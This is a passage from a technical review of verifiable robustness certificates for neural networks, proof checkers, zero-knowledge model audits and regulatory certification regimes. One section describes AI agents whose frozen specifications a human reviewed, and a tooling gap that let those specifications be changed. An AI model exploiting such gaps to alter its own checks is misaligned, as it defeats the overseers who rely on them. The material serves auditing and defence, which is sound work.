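Other verifiers split cases in a similar way. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, notes that the tool already records why combinations of active and inactive units are impossible, so it could produce proofs with little extra work. Duong and colleagues have since developed a proof format and a checker for it. A format can also omit the vectors and list only the splits, which shortens the proof but requires the checker to solve a linear problem at every leaf.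 This takes more code and time.

### Proof sizes and failed checks

Isac and colleagues tested their method on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou returned "holds" for 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs had 1.46 million leaves in total. Recording the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time. Checking them took an average of 66.5% less time than the original verification.

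The check failed at only 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. But a single failed leaf makes a proof incomplete, and 16 of the 113 proofs had at least one. Isac and colleagues suspected rounding errors. They passed the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, and it confirmed each one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right, but an auditor would have been correct to reject the 16 faulty proofs until someone repaired them.

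Proof size was a bigger obstacle. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), the original method used up its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Marabou stored every lemma it learned, including many that the final proof didn't use.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues remove lemmas in two stages. They first trace each leaf's vector back to the bounds it uses, then to the lemmas behind those bounds, and so on. They delete every lemma that this search doesn't reach. In the second stage, they look for lemmas that the contradiction doesn't need. Each leaf in the example reaches −0.5, so a lemma that lowered the sum by only 0.2 would be unnecessary, because −0.3 is still a contradiction. The lemma b ≤ 0 has to stay because without it the best bound is b ≤ 1, and the sum rises to +0.5.

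The table shows average results for four of their six benchmarks, using both stages.

| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before | Checking after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s | +11% |
| Safety of control systems | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 3 s | +7% |
| Robustness on handwritten digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | +24% |
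| Networks with other piecewise-linear units | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −2% |

For the handwritten digits, checking the original proofs took longer than verification, which averaged 1,278 seconds. A proof doesn't always save the auditor computing time. Its main benefit is that the auditor can rely on simpler software. The first stage alone eliminated the memory failures on ACAS Xu and raised the number of properties with a proof from 82 to 107, although 29 queries then hit the five-hour time limit.

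In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose proving the property for a smaller network. They merge units with similar outputs into an interval that covers everything those units can contribute to the next layer. In their example, three units output 0, 0 and between 0.09 and 0.11, and the next layer weights them by 1, 1 and −5. Together the units contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so the smaller network adds that interval in their place.

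The certificate then has two parts. One proves that the property holds for the smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network's possible outputs include every output of the original. For the second part, the checker only has to confirm that the remaining weights are unchanged and that the intervals are right. If the intervals are too wide to prove the property, the method restores some units and tries again. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and had not yet implemented or tested it, so the expected savings are a conjecture.

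### Who checks the checker

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it can have bugs and rounding errors too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. They proved that its central step is correct, meaning that any vector it accepts rules out every solution in that leaf. The new checker also checks splits and lemmas, but they left a soundness proof for the complete checker to later work.

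Exact arithmetic is generally slower than floating-point arithmetic, so an auditor might run Marabou's checker on every certificate and the Imandra version on a random sample. Only the sampled certificates would then have the stronger guarantee.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) addresses both speed and trust, but for general logic solvers such as z3 rather than for neural networks. These solvers return "unsatisfiable" when a set of conditions has no solution, which corresponds to "holds" from a neural network verifier. Philipp's certificates for linear arithmetic also contain Farkas multipliers.

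Most certificate formats in Philipp's system have two checkers. The first comes from Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every theorem. The second is a faster Rust program that the tool Verus has verified against a copy of the same specification. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, about 132,000 lines. A human reviewed only the specifications, about 5,100 lines that define what a valid proof is and what it establishes. After the review, the system freezes the specifications and blocks the agents from changing them.

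Verus relies on z3, so Philipp also used the checkers to certify the z3 answers behind the checkers' own verification. These answers and those from 17 example programs totaled 3,726, and the system certified all of them. Both checkers accepted 3,710, and the other 16 involved a type of arithmetic for which only one checker exists. Certification took about as long as verification by Verus. Philipp notes that the format was designed for this kind of code, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other programs.

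The system also found errors in three established proof checkers, which accepted "proofs" of false statements. One of them accepted a bare claim of contradiction with no reasons. Philipp also found defects in five solvers, including z3, some of which gave wrong "unsatisfiable" answers. The developers fixed several of these defects within days of the reports. An auditor therefore shouldn't trust a checker merely because it is small and widely used.

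Even a verified checker depends on other components. Philipp publishes a list of them, called a trust manifest, which includes the core of Isabelle, the compilers, the part of Verus that reads Rust code, the programs that read input files, the code that prints the verdict and the human review of the specifications. At one stage, a checker deliberately altered to print "verified" for every rejected proof still passed verification, because the output was not yet part of what Verus had to prove.

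Philipp then tested the whole system with deliberate defects. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools around them had six gaps, one of which allowed changes to frozen specifications. Philipp closed all six, though new variants might still get through. An auditor therefore has to run a trusted copy of the checker, because a soundness theorem gives no protection if the applicant can alter the specification or the printed verdict.

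Two checkers can also share an error. Nearly all of Philipp's agents used the same AI model, and the agents writing the Rust checkers read the Isabelle definitions. The two soundness proofs rest on different tools, which limits the risk of a shared error in the checkers' logic, but a mistake in the common specification would affect both.

### A valid proof of the wrong problem

A checker can work correctly and still accept a proof that has nothing to do with the certificate. Philipp found this problem in Sundance, a new logic solver that produces proofs. Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions, so it could report a contradiction that involved a withdrawn condition and supply a valid proof for it. Philipp's verified checker accepted that proof because the conditions in it did contradict each other, even though they were not the conditions in the input.

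Suppose an applicant has to prove the small network robust by showing that f(x) < 1.5 for all x between −2 and 2. The claim is false, since f(2) = 2. The applicant submits the earlier proof, whose root restricts x to the range from −1 to 1. If the checker takes the input range from the proof file, every step is correct and the proof passes. If it computes the range from the agreed property, the sum for x ≥ 0 becomes −1.5 + 2 = 0.5 and the proof fails.

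Cryptographers call the remedy statement binding: the checker has to tie the proof to one exact statement. For a robustness certificate, the auditor's checker should build the query as follows:

1. Confirm that the model file matches the commitment or published hash.
2. Derive the network's equations from the weights.
3. Compute the input ranges from x₀, ε and the agreed preprocessing.
4. Add the conditions for a counterexample from the agreed property.
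5. Reject any proof that starts from other constraints.

Philipp's checkers for z3 compare each assumption in a proof with the current conditions of the input. If the proof relies on an assumption that isn't among those conditions, the checker reports only that the assumption leads to a contradiction and never counts the query as certified. If the weights are secret, the auditor can't directly check that the equations come from the committed weights, so the applicant has to prove this in zero knowledge.

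A proof may also cover only a simplified version of the original query. The 2022 version of Marabou preprocessed the query before it began producing the proof, and the proof did not cover that step. Anyone relying on the proof therefore had to trust that the simplified query had a solution whenever the original did.

A robustness certificate may also need several proofs. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues divided each query about a handwritten digit into nine, one for each wrong digit the network might output. The image is certified only if all nine queries have valid proofs. The auditor's checker has to generate the queries itself, because an applicant could otherwise leave out any that fail.

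The programs that read the files also need testing. During development of Philipp's system, two of them split the same text into different symbols, and a false query passed both stages of checking. The producing agents' tests had all passed, and an independent reviewer found the fault only by constructing a specific example. Philipp now compares these programs on millions of randomly generated and altered files.

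### What a valid proof leaves open

Proofs can become too long to use, because each level of splits can double the number of leaves. At the average speed of Marabou's checker on ACAS Xu, about 4,550 vectors per second, a full tree with 30 levels would take almost three days to check, and one with 50 levels would take nearly 8,000 years. Verifiers avoid most splits by tightening bounds, so real trees are far smaller, but a true property isn't guaranteed to have a proof of manageable size.

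Exact arithmetic in the checker prevents rounding errors in the check but not in the deployed network. Slack in the proof can cover the network's rounding errors. The multipliers in the example also prove the stronger claim f(x) < 1.4, since each leaf still reaches −0.4. If rounding in the deployed network changes y by less than 0.1, the output stays below 1.5. The auditor needs a separate proof of that rounding bound.

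Philipp's system can certify some statements about floating-point numbers directly, including addition and multiplication with the usual rounding. In principle, someone could describe a network's deployed arithmetic this way if the order of additions is fixed. That would turn every operation into a large logical formula, so the method seems unlikely to handle more than small networks.

Finally, a proof establishes only a point claim, so it gives no protection against an applicant who selects easy inputs.

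### Why sampled certificates have no comparable proof

A Farkas proof is valid however the applicant found it, even if they tried 1,000 tools and discarded 999 failures. In randomized smoothing, by contrast, the vote count supports the certified radius only if the noise was drawn honestly, and a checker can't determine that from a list of noise vectors and votes.

Suppose the base classifier returns a class on only 40% of noisy copies of an input, so the smoothed classifier has no certified radius for that class. Among 250,000 noisy copies, about 100,000 will vote for the class. If the model owner submits a file containing only those copies, the vote appears unanimous and the usual formula gives a radius of 3.81σ. A checker can rerun the model on every copy in the file and confirm every vote, but this proves that 100,000 favourable noise vectors exist and gives almost no information about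 how common they are.

A proof that did not depend on sampling would have to establish the vote share itself, by measuring how much of the Gaussian distribution lies in the region of input space where the base classifier returns the class. For an ImageNet photograph, this region has 150,528 dimensions. A verifier could in principle bound the share by splitting the space into cases, but the proof would grow exponentially, as before, and would have to cover a much larger region than a small ball around the image.

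If the applicant has committed to the model and a public rule generates the noise vectors from a seed that neither side could influence, the model's votes on that noise are exactly determined. A checker can then confirm the votes by repeating the runs or by checking a cryptographic proof of them. The certificate still has the error rate α of an honest run.

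## Certificates for models whose weights stay secret

An auditor can check a proof tree without trusting the verifier that produced it, but still needs the model's weights. Many applicants will not share them, because competitors could copy the model and attackers could search it for weaknesses or private training data.

Zhong and colleagues' PANDA protocol avoids much of this conflict by replacing the auditor's check of the weights with a zero-knowledge proof.

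### How PANDA works

PANDA proves the result of a CROWN calculation. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units, and suppose the wrong class's score minus the right class's score is

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) − 0.6.

The prediction is robust if g(x) ≤ 0 over the whole range. To bound g from above, CROWN needs a line above ReLU(x), which has a positive sign, and a line below ReLU(x + 0.5), which has a negative sign. On this range, ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(x + 0.5) ≥ x + 0.5, which gives

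g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x + 0.5) − 0.6 = −x/2 − 0.6.

The right side is largest at x = −1, where it equals −0.1, so the wrong class never wins. In a deeper network, CROWN works back from the output to the input. At each layer it replaces every unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, and then substitutes the layer's weights. The lines depend on the range of each unit's input, so CROWN first computes these ranges with a similar backward pass for every earlier layer.

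PANDA adds a proof to this calculation:

1. Agree. The applicant and the auditor settle the input x₀, the radius ε, the architecture and the claim C · f(x) ≤ u for all x in the ball. For robustness, each row of C subtracts the right class's score from the score of one wrong class, and u is 0.
2. Compute. The applicant runs CROWN in whole-number arithmetic and keeps every intermediate result.
3. Commit. The applicant commits to the weights, the lines, the ranges and all intermediate matrices.
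4. Prove the matrix steps. The applicant proves that each intermediate matrix follows from the one before it.
5. Validate the lines. For every unit, the applicant proves that the upper line never falls below the activation function within the unit's range, and that the lower line never rises above it.
6. Compare. The applicant proves that the final upper bound is at most u.

As with proof trees, the auditor must check that the claim covers every wrong class, so C needs nine rows for handwritten digits.

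The applicant does the second step outside the proof because searching for good lines can be slow, while checking a given line takes only a few comparisons. To prove a matrix product, the applicant encodes the matrices as polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so comparing them at a random point, drawn after the commitment, almost certainly exposes a false product. To prove the split into positive and negative entries, the applicant shows that pairs of committed numbers such as (5, 5) and (−3, 0) appear in a public table of ReLU values.

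Whole numbers also require rounding. The applicant represents a real number x by an integer q ≈ S · x, where S is a scaling factor, and has to rescale after multiplications. To show that q₂ is the correctly rounded version of q₁, the applicant commits to the remainder r and proves

S₂ · q₁ = S₁ · q₂ + r, with 0 ≤ r < S₁.

PANDA hides the weights but reveals the architecture, although an applicant could hide the network's exact size by padding it with dummy units. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) note that earlier proof systems for image networks also reveal the architecture, and they have begun work on hiding it.

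### Why four points are enough

For S-shaped activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, the fifth step can establish that a line is valid for every input between a unit's lower limit l and upper limit u by checking it at the right four points. An arbitrary sample of points would not be enough, because the input can take infinitely many values in that range and the line could fail between the sampled ones.

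Let σ be the activation function, h(z) = az + b the proposed upper line and h(z) − σ(z) the gap between them. The line is valid if the gap is never negative from l to u. The gap is smallest either at one of the two ends or at a point in between where the line and the curve have the same slope, so σ′(z) = a. The slope of an S-shaped function rises until z = 0 and falls afterwards, so it equals a at most twice, at some z₁ ≤ 0 and some z₂ ≥ 0. If the gap is not negative at l, u, z₁ and z₂, it cannot be negative anywhere in the range.

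But these points may lie outside the range. For tanh between −1.5 and 0.2, CROWN uses the straight line through the curve's two end points, which has a slope of about 0.65. The curve has that slope at z₁ ≈ −0.68 and z₂ ≈ 0.68. At z₂ the line is about 0.08 below the curve, but this doesn't matter because the unit's input never exceeds 0.2. If the applicant declared z₂ out of range, that would reveal something about the range and therefore about the weights.

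Zhong and colleagues replace the declaration with one condition that covers both cases:

(u − z₂) · (h(z₂) − σ(z₂)) ≥ 0.

If z₂ lies inside the range, the first factor is positive, so the gap must be at least zero. In the tanh example, both factors are negative and their product is about 0.04, so the line meets the condition. The condition rejects some valid lines, but Zhong and colleagues prove that the lines CROWN chooses always meet it. A mirrored version of the condition covers the lower lines.

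ReLU needs less work. It is convex, so the line between its two end points never falls below it. For the lower line, the applicant proves that the intercept is 0 and that the slope a satisfies a(a − 1) = 0, so a is 0 or 1.

### Time and proof size

Zhong and colleagues ran each proof on a single processor core. The table shows average results for some of their networks.

| Network | Plain CROWN | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
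|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units | 0.00013 s | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| Medical queries, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units | 0.00013 s | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| Digits, three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| The same size with sigmoid | 0.47 s | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |
| The same size with tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

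For the three largest networks, which have 2.9 million parameters each, proving took about four to six minutes, or 500 to 730 times as long as plain CROWN. Checking a proof took the auditor 22 to 31 times as long as running CROWN on open weights. Table lookups accounted for 62% to 98% of the proving time in the six networks that Zhong and colleagues examined in detail.

These times all come from code that omits the zero-knowledge versions of its components, so its proofs could leak information about the weights. Zhong and colleagues warn against using this code to protect a confidential model. They estimate that the zero-knowledge versions would slow proving by only a small constant factor, but they did not measure this.

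Even so, PANDA can handle much larger networks than its main predecessor. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies individual fairness, which here means that a decision doesn't depend on sensitive features such as race, even if the other features change by up to ε. It sets the sensitive features to each possible combination of values, finds a robustness radius for each combination and reports the smallest. Finding each radius is a local robustness problem.

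Their algorithm finds a radius by using the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each. It starts in the region that contains the input and crosses the nearest walls first until it reaches one where the prediction changes. Proving the exact distance to a wall takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm uses the distance to the infinite plane that contains the wall. This plane is never farther away than the wall, so the reported radius can be too small but not too large. On a dataset of German credit applicants, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 KB.

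The number of regions can double with every additional unit. Zhong and colleagues reran FairProof on their smallest digit network, which has 20 hidden units. They had to write the preprocessing code themselves because it was never released. Preprocessing took 32 minutes. Of the five proofs they attempted, four ran for more than an hour without finishing and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 gigabytes. With two hidden layers of 20 units, preprocessing alone ran for more than 12 hours.

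On the one tiny network that both systems could handle, PANDA needed 35 seconds and FairProof needed 66. FairProof's proof was much smaller, at 19 KB compared with PANDA's 4 MB, and took 0.02 seconds to check compared with 1.2. Han's sampled tests avoid the exponential search, but they support only a weaker claim.

PANDA's running time grows polynomially, but still quickly. Once the matrix calculations dominate, layers ten times as wide take about 1,000 times as long. At that rate, a 226-second run would take about 2.6 days.

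### Rounding

A valid PANDA proof shows that the whole numbers the applicant committed to satisfy CROWN's equations after rounding. Zhong and colleagues say they have not shown that this makes even the quantized network robust, let alone a floating-point version.

One reason is that the rescaling rule always rounds down, which is safe for a lower bound but can make an upper bound too small. Suppose the true upper bound on the wrong class's lead is 0.4 rounding steps. CROWN would not certify the input, but after rounding down, the bound is 0 and the claim passes. The proof confirms only that the applicant followed the rule correctly. The lookup tables also introduce error, because they contain values of tanh only at evenly spaced points, while the four-point argument assumes exact values.

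In the experiments, PANDA's final bounds differed from CROWN's by at most 6.3% on average for any network at 14-bit precision, and by 12.6% for the small FairProof network at 8 bits. Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA only on claims that CROWN had already certified, and PANDA certified all of them. The experiment therefore could not have revealed a false certificate for a claim that CROWN rejects.

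Another system from 2026, Azkaban, closes this gap. It bounds each unit's value differently, by describing it as a center plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. According to Zhong and colleagues, it also tracks rounding errors with interval analysis, so the result is provably sound despite quantization. They report that PANDA generates proofs faster and that its proofs are much smaller. Azkaban's guarantee seems worth the extra time for an auditor who suspects the applicant, because the applicant could design the network to exploit rounding.

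Zhong and colleagues suggest that PANDA could adopt Azkaban's analysis. An auditor could also set u below 0, so that the wrong class must lose by more than the largest error that rounding can cause. But someone would first have to prove how large that error can be.

### Who picks the points, and who sees them

Zhong and colleagues tried 100 inputs for most networks and ran PANDA only on those that CROWN could certify. For the digit networks, they first removed the images that the network misclassified. This is a fair way to measure speed, since there is no proof to time when the bound fails. CROWN certified 54 of 100 inputs for the model that rates medical queries as high or low risk, 18 for one that chooses actions for a lunar lander and only 3 for one that detects text written by bots. Because the inputs are selected outside the proof, an applicant could publish the three proofs for the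 bot detector without disclosing the 97 failures.

To support a claim about the population, the applicant has to commit to the model before the auditor draws the points, as in commit-sample-prove. PANDA's proof is compatible with this order but doesn't enforce it. Suppose the hospital's auditor draws 10,000 patient records after the commitment and sets the pass mark at 68%. The hospital then has to supply 6,800 valid proofs, each for the record's true label, and every record without a proof counts as a failure. If each proof takes 226 seconds, generating them takes 18 days on one core, or a little over four hours on 100 cores. The auditor needs 18 hours to check the proofs, which total about 116 gigabytes.

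The applicant sees all of these records, so the auditor cannot use them to test a later model. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, a system that hides the auditor's data as well as the weights. The two sides run CROWN together on numbers that neither can read.

To do this, they split every secret number into two random-looking shares. If they count modulo 100, for example, they can split 7 into 62 and 45. Each side can add its own shares to obtain a share of the sum. To multiply two secrets x and y, they use random numbers a and b and the product c = ab, which a trusted dealer has already split between them. They reveal e = x − a and d = y − b, which disclose nothing because a and b are random, and then compute shares of

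xy = c + d · a + e · b + e · d.

As in PANDA, case distinctions could leak information. If the two sides handled active and inactive units differently, they would learn the state of each unit. Song and colleagues therefore compute the slope of every line with the same formula,

ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + 0.0001),

where l and u are the limits of the unit's input. The result is 0 for an inactive unit, almost 1 for an active one and otherwise close to the slope of the line through the end points. The small constant prevents a division by zero.

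In tests, SecureCROWN always gave the same verdict as plain CROWN, taking 0.1 to 200 seconds depending on the network and the connection. The model owner does not learn the input, the radius, the two classes being compared or the verdict, so an auditor could reuse the same hidden points many times. The system works only for fully connected ReLU networks, and each run compares only two classes.

The main weakness is that the security proof assumes the dealer colludes with neither side and both sides follow the protocol, which a dishonest applicant might not do. Song and colleagues outline an upgrade to handle parties who deviate from it, but the applicant could still enter the weights of a different, more robust model unless a commitment fixes which weights to use. SecureCROWN also produces no proof that others can check, so anyone relying on the certificate has to trust the auditor. The auditor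 learns the numerical bound as well as the verdict, and many such bounds might reveal something about the weights.

### Linking the certificate to the deployed model

A provider can still swap the model after certification. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical vendor who fine-tunes a model for safety even though this lowers its performance, publishes the safety results and then serves the version without the fine-tuning.

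A customer can use a robustness certificate to check, with little computation, whether the provider has swapped the committed model for another. If the certificate covers the ball around x₀, the committed model gives the same answer everywhere in that ball. A different answer inside the ball is therefore evidence of a swap, unless rounding explains the difference. Matching answers are only weak evidence against a swap, because another model may agree at those points, and a provider who recognizes the queries can send them to the certified model.

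A proof for each answer is more reliable. South and colleagues use zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without contacting the prover. The provider publishes a hash of the weights and proves, for every input in a public test set, that the model whose weights have this hash produces the stated output. A customer can later request such a proof for an answer they received and compare the hashes. South and colleagues demonstrated this for ordinary model outputs, not for robustness certificates.

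An auditor can calculate the accuracy from such a bundle by counting the correct outputs. The bundle's guarantee is easier to state than that of a single proof of accuracy. Luck and colleagues note that zkCNN precisely defines soundness for one prediction, requiring that a dishonest applicant be unable to get a false output accepted as the committed model's. But zkCNN gives no security definition for its proof of accuracy, so that proof's formal guarantee is unclear.

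The zkSNARKs that South and colleagues use depend on secret random numbers from a one-time setup. Someone who kept these numbers could undermine the proofs, so an applicant must not run the setup alone. South and colleagues rely on a public procedure with many contributors, which is secure if at least one deletes their part. The commitment scheme in PANDA needs no such setup.

Proofs of inference are still slow. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that nonlinear operations take a lot of computation to prove and that the usual fixed-point numbers reduce precision. In South and colleagues' tests, one proof took 3.1 seconds for an image network with 20,000 parameters. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, proving took 46 minutes per token and required a 219-gigabyte key, although checking took under 3 seconds. Newer systems are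 far faster. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, cites 150 seconds per token on one core for Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would still take about 42 hours of computing.

South and colleagues suggest two ways to handle the delay. In the first, which they call "predict, then prove", the provider answers at once and delivers the proof later. This suits a hospital that must account for its decisions afterwards, but it doesn't protect a patient who needs treatment before the proof arrives. The second is to demand proofs for only a random selection of answers, as in Kang and colleagues' protocol. For the small image network, 300 such proofs would take about 16 minutes. Each proof shows that the committed model gives the answer in question, but not that the provider actually ran that model to produce it.

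The robustness certificate and the proofs of inference also have to refer to the same weights. PANDA and the system of South and colleagues use different commitment schemes, so an auditor cannot check this by comparing the two commitments. The applicant would have to prove that both contain the same numbers, with the same rounding. It would be simpler to deploy the whole-number model from the certificate and use one commitment for both the certificate and the proofs.

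A provider could also issue a robustness certificate with every answer, as FairProof does for fairness. (FairProof assumes the provider has committed to the model, but Yadav and colleagues did not implement the commitment.) The input x₀ lies inside its own ball, so a proof that no wrong class can win anywhere in the ball also establishes the committed model's answer at x₀. The customer then needs no separate proof of inference, and the applicant cannot influence the choice of points. For the model that rates medical queries, certificates for 1,000 patients would take about 6.4 hours on one core. But CROWN certified only 54 of the 100 test inputs for that model. If patients' queries resemble those inputs, almost half the patients would receive no robustness certificate and would still need an ordinary proof of inference.

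## Who controls tests and tools under existing certification rules

The rules an auditor works under largely determine whether it can insist on fresh test points or on running its own verifier. Regulators wrote the rules below without robustness certificates in mind, but they faced the same questions about who controls tests and tools.

| Regime | Who picks the tests | Who runs them, with which tools | What the outside body can see |
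|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control | Applicant | Applicant, with its own tools | Nothing before the sale |
| EU AI Act, notified body | Applicant, though the body can add tests | Applicant, or the body if it is not satisfied | Documents and data, the model only as a last resort |
| US cryptographic algorithms | Government server | Accredited laboratory, possibly the applicant's own | Outputs, but not the implementation |
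| US sources of randomness | A published standard | Independent laboratory, with a government analysis tool | Samples and documents |
| Aviation software | Applicant | Applicant, with tools it has shown to be reliable | Plans and evidence |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | No stated rule | No stated rule | "Reasonably necessary" materials |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. The provider (the Act's name for the applicant) must complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) describes an internal route in Annex VI and a third-party route in Annex VII.

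On the internal route, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that development followed them. No outside body takes part before the sale, though authorities can investigate later. This route applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may take it only if they have fully applied official standards.

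On the third-party route, the auditor is a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has designated. The European Commission's *Annex VII* text gives it four kinds of access:

1. Documents. The body examines the provider's technical documentation.
2. Data. Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate by remote connection.
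3. Tests. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. Model. It can see the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Trade-secret law still applies.

A notified body with access to the data can look for test points that also appear in the training set. But the annex does not require any test points to be new to the provider, even when the body runs the tests. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects assessors to have access to manufacturers' data and, if necessary, to independent, well-documented data sets for additional tests, according to its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

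The annex doesn't mention robustness certificates, but the last-resort rule would affect the two main kinds differently. A notified body that can run the model could repeat randomized smoothing with its own noise, but it would need the weights to run a verifier. A provider might argue that a zero-knowledge proof is one of the reasonable means the body has to exhaust before it can ask for the weights.

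Some of the annex's rules make it harder for a provider to keep applying until it passes. The provider chooses the notified body but must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another one. Under Article 45 of the Act, notified bodies inform each other of certificates they have refused. Neither rule requires the provider to disclose how many tests it ran and discarded before applying.

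After certification, the provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance. The certificate must include the data needed to identify the system, which could be a hash of the weights, though the annex doesn't require one. The Act relies on penalties rather than cryptographic commitments. A provider that gives a notified body false information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover.

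Neither route is compulsory yet. The amendments, whose official texts are collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. They moved the starting date for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of assessment frameworks in the member states, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

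The amendments left Annexes VI and VII unchanged but changed who applies them in some cases. The Commission's AI Office is now responsible for third-party assessments of certain systems, mainly those built on the provider's own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms. The provider applies to the Commission, which delegates the tests to a notified body and can withdraw the job if the body performs it badly. The provider still pays the body directly but apparently no longer chooses it.

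Makers of regulated products follow their own sector's assessment procedure, but Annex VII's provisions on data, tests and model access still apply. A company that sold a model like the hospital's as a medical device could therefore face the same last-resort rule.

### Cryptographic software in the United States

The US programme for cryptographic software takes the choice of test cases away from the applicant. The US and Canadian governments accept validated cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting, for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. The algorithms inside a module need their own validation first. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes how this works:

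1. The laboratory tells NIST's server what the implementation supports, for example which message lengths a hash function accepts.
2. The server generates test vectors, which are inputs that match those capabilities.
3. The implementation processes the inputs, and the laboratory returns the outputs.
4. The server checks the outputs and gives a verdict.

This works because a public standard fixes the right output for every input. NIST can therefore publish its generating program, the *Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System Generators and Validators* (2022), and offer a free demonstration server. An applicant who practises with these tools gains little by memorising answers, as long as the real test uses new inputs. A robustness auditor has no such standard, so every new test point needs its own label and verification run.

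Under the programme, NIST never receives the implementation and does not run the test vectors itself. The server can check that the outputs are correct but not which program produced them, so NIST relies on the laboratory to establish that. This weakness also affects audits of secret models.

The laboratory may belong to the applicant. In its accreditation handbook, NIST (2022) lets a "first-party" laboratory run algorithm tests on its own company's products. The tester must not be on the development team, and the laboratory must keep its records for at least five years and be able to reproduce its results. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-162-2025* (2025) clarifies that a laboratory is also first-party if one company controls both the laboratory and the product's maker, for example by owning more than half of the shares. In either case, the laboratory must be organizationally independent.

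NIST is stricter about entropy sources, the components that supply the unpredictable bits random number generators start from. Only third-party laboratories may test them. The server can't check an entropy source against known answers, so the laboratory has to submit samples of the source's output. According to *Entropy Source Validation Testing*, a service page of the accredited laboratory atsec, it must submit one million samples from a continuous run and 1,000 samples after each of 1,000 restarts.

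NIST's *Entropy Validation Server* (2016) then runs a statistical tool on the samples to estimate how much randomness they contain. A human reviewer decides whether the accompanying documents justify the claim. The documents matter because the tool rates the output of a good pseudo-random generator as just as random, although anyone who knows the seed can predict that output.

The laboratory can have someone else collect the samples, but it then has to show how it obtained the assurances that the standard requires. The handbook also specifies that data is collected once for each product configuration. It gives no reason, but the rule prevents an equivalent of seed selection.

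### Tool qualification in aviation

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a tool may replace a required check only if someone verifies its output or the applicant qualifies the tool. Qualification requires evidence that the tool does what the applicant relies on it to do. The level of qualification needed depends on the harm an error in the tool could cause. The table shows the levels for software whose failure could be catastrophic, where level 1 is the strictest.

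| What the tool does | Qualification level |
|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software, as a code generator does | 1 |
| Automates a check, and its result also justifies skipping other work | 4 |
| Automates a check and replaces nothing else | 5 |

A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the evidence required for each level. At level 5, the applicant mainly has to show that the tool meets its stated requirements in the environment where it will run, and doesn't need the tool developer's design records. The applicant selects and qualifies the tool, and the aviation authority reviews the evidence. For the most critical software, someone other than its developer must do many of the checks.

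A neural network verifier would presumably need level 4 or 5, depending on whether the applicant used its results to drop other tests. If a separate program checked every proof, the applicant might only have to qualify that program. DO-333, a supplement on formal methods (mathematical proofs about software), also requires a justification that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false. SobolBox could not meet that requirement because it relies on sampling.

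These standards predate most work on verifying neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes formal methods as a promising way to show that a trained model is robust, although so far mainly for smaller models. The paper is non-binding guidance for early applicants.

### Independent audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must be audited every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

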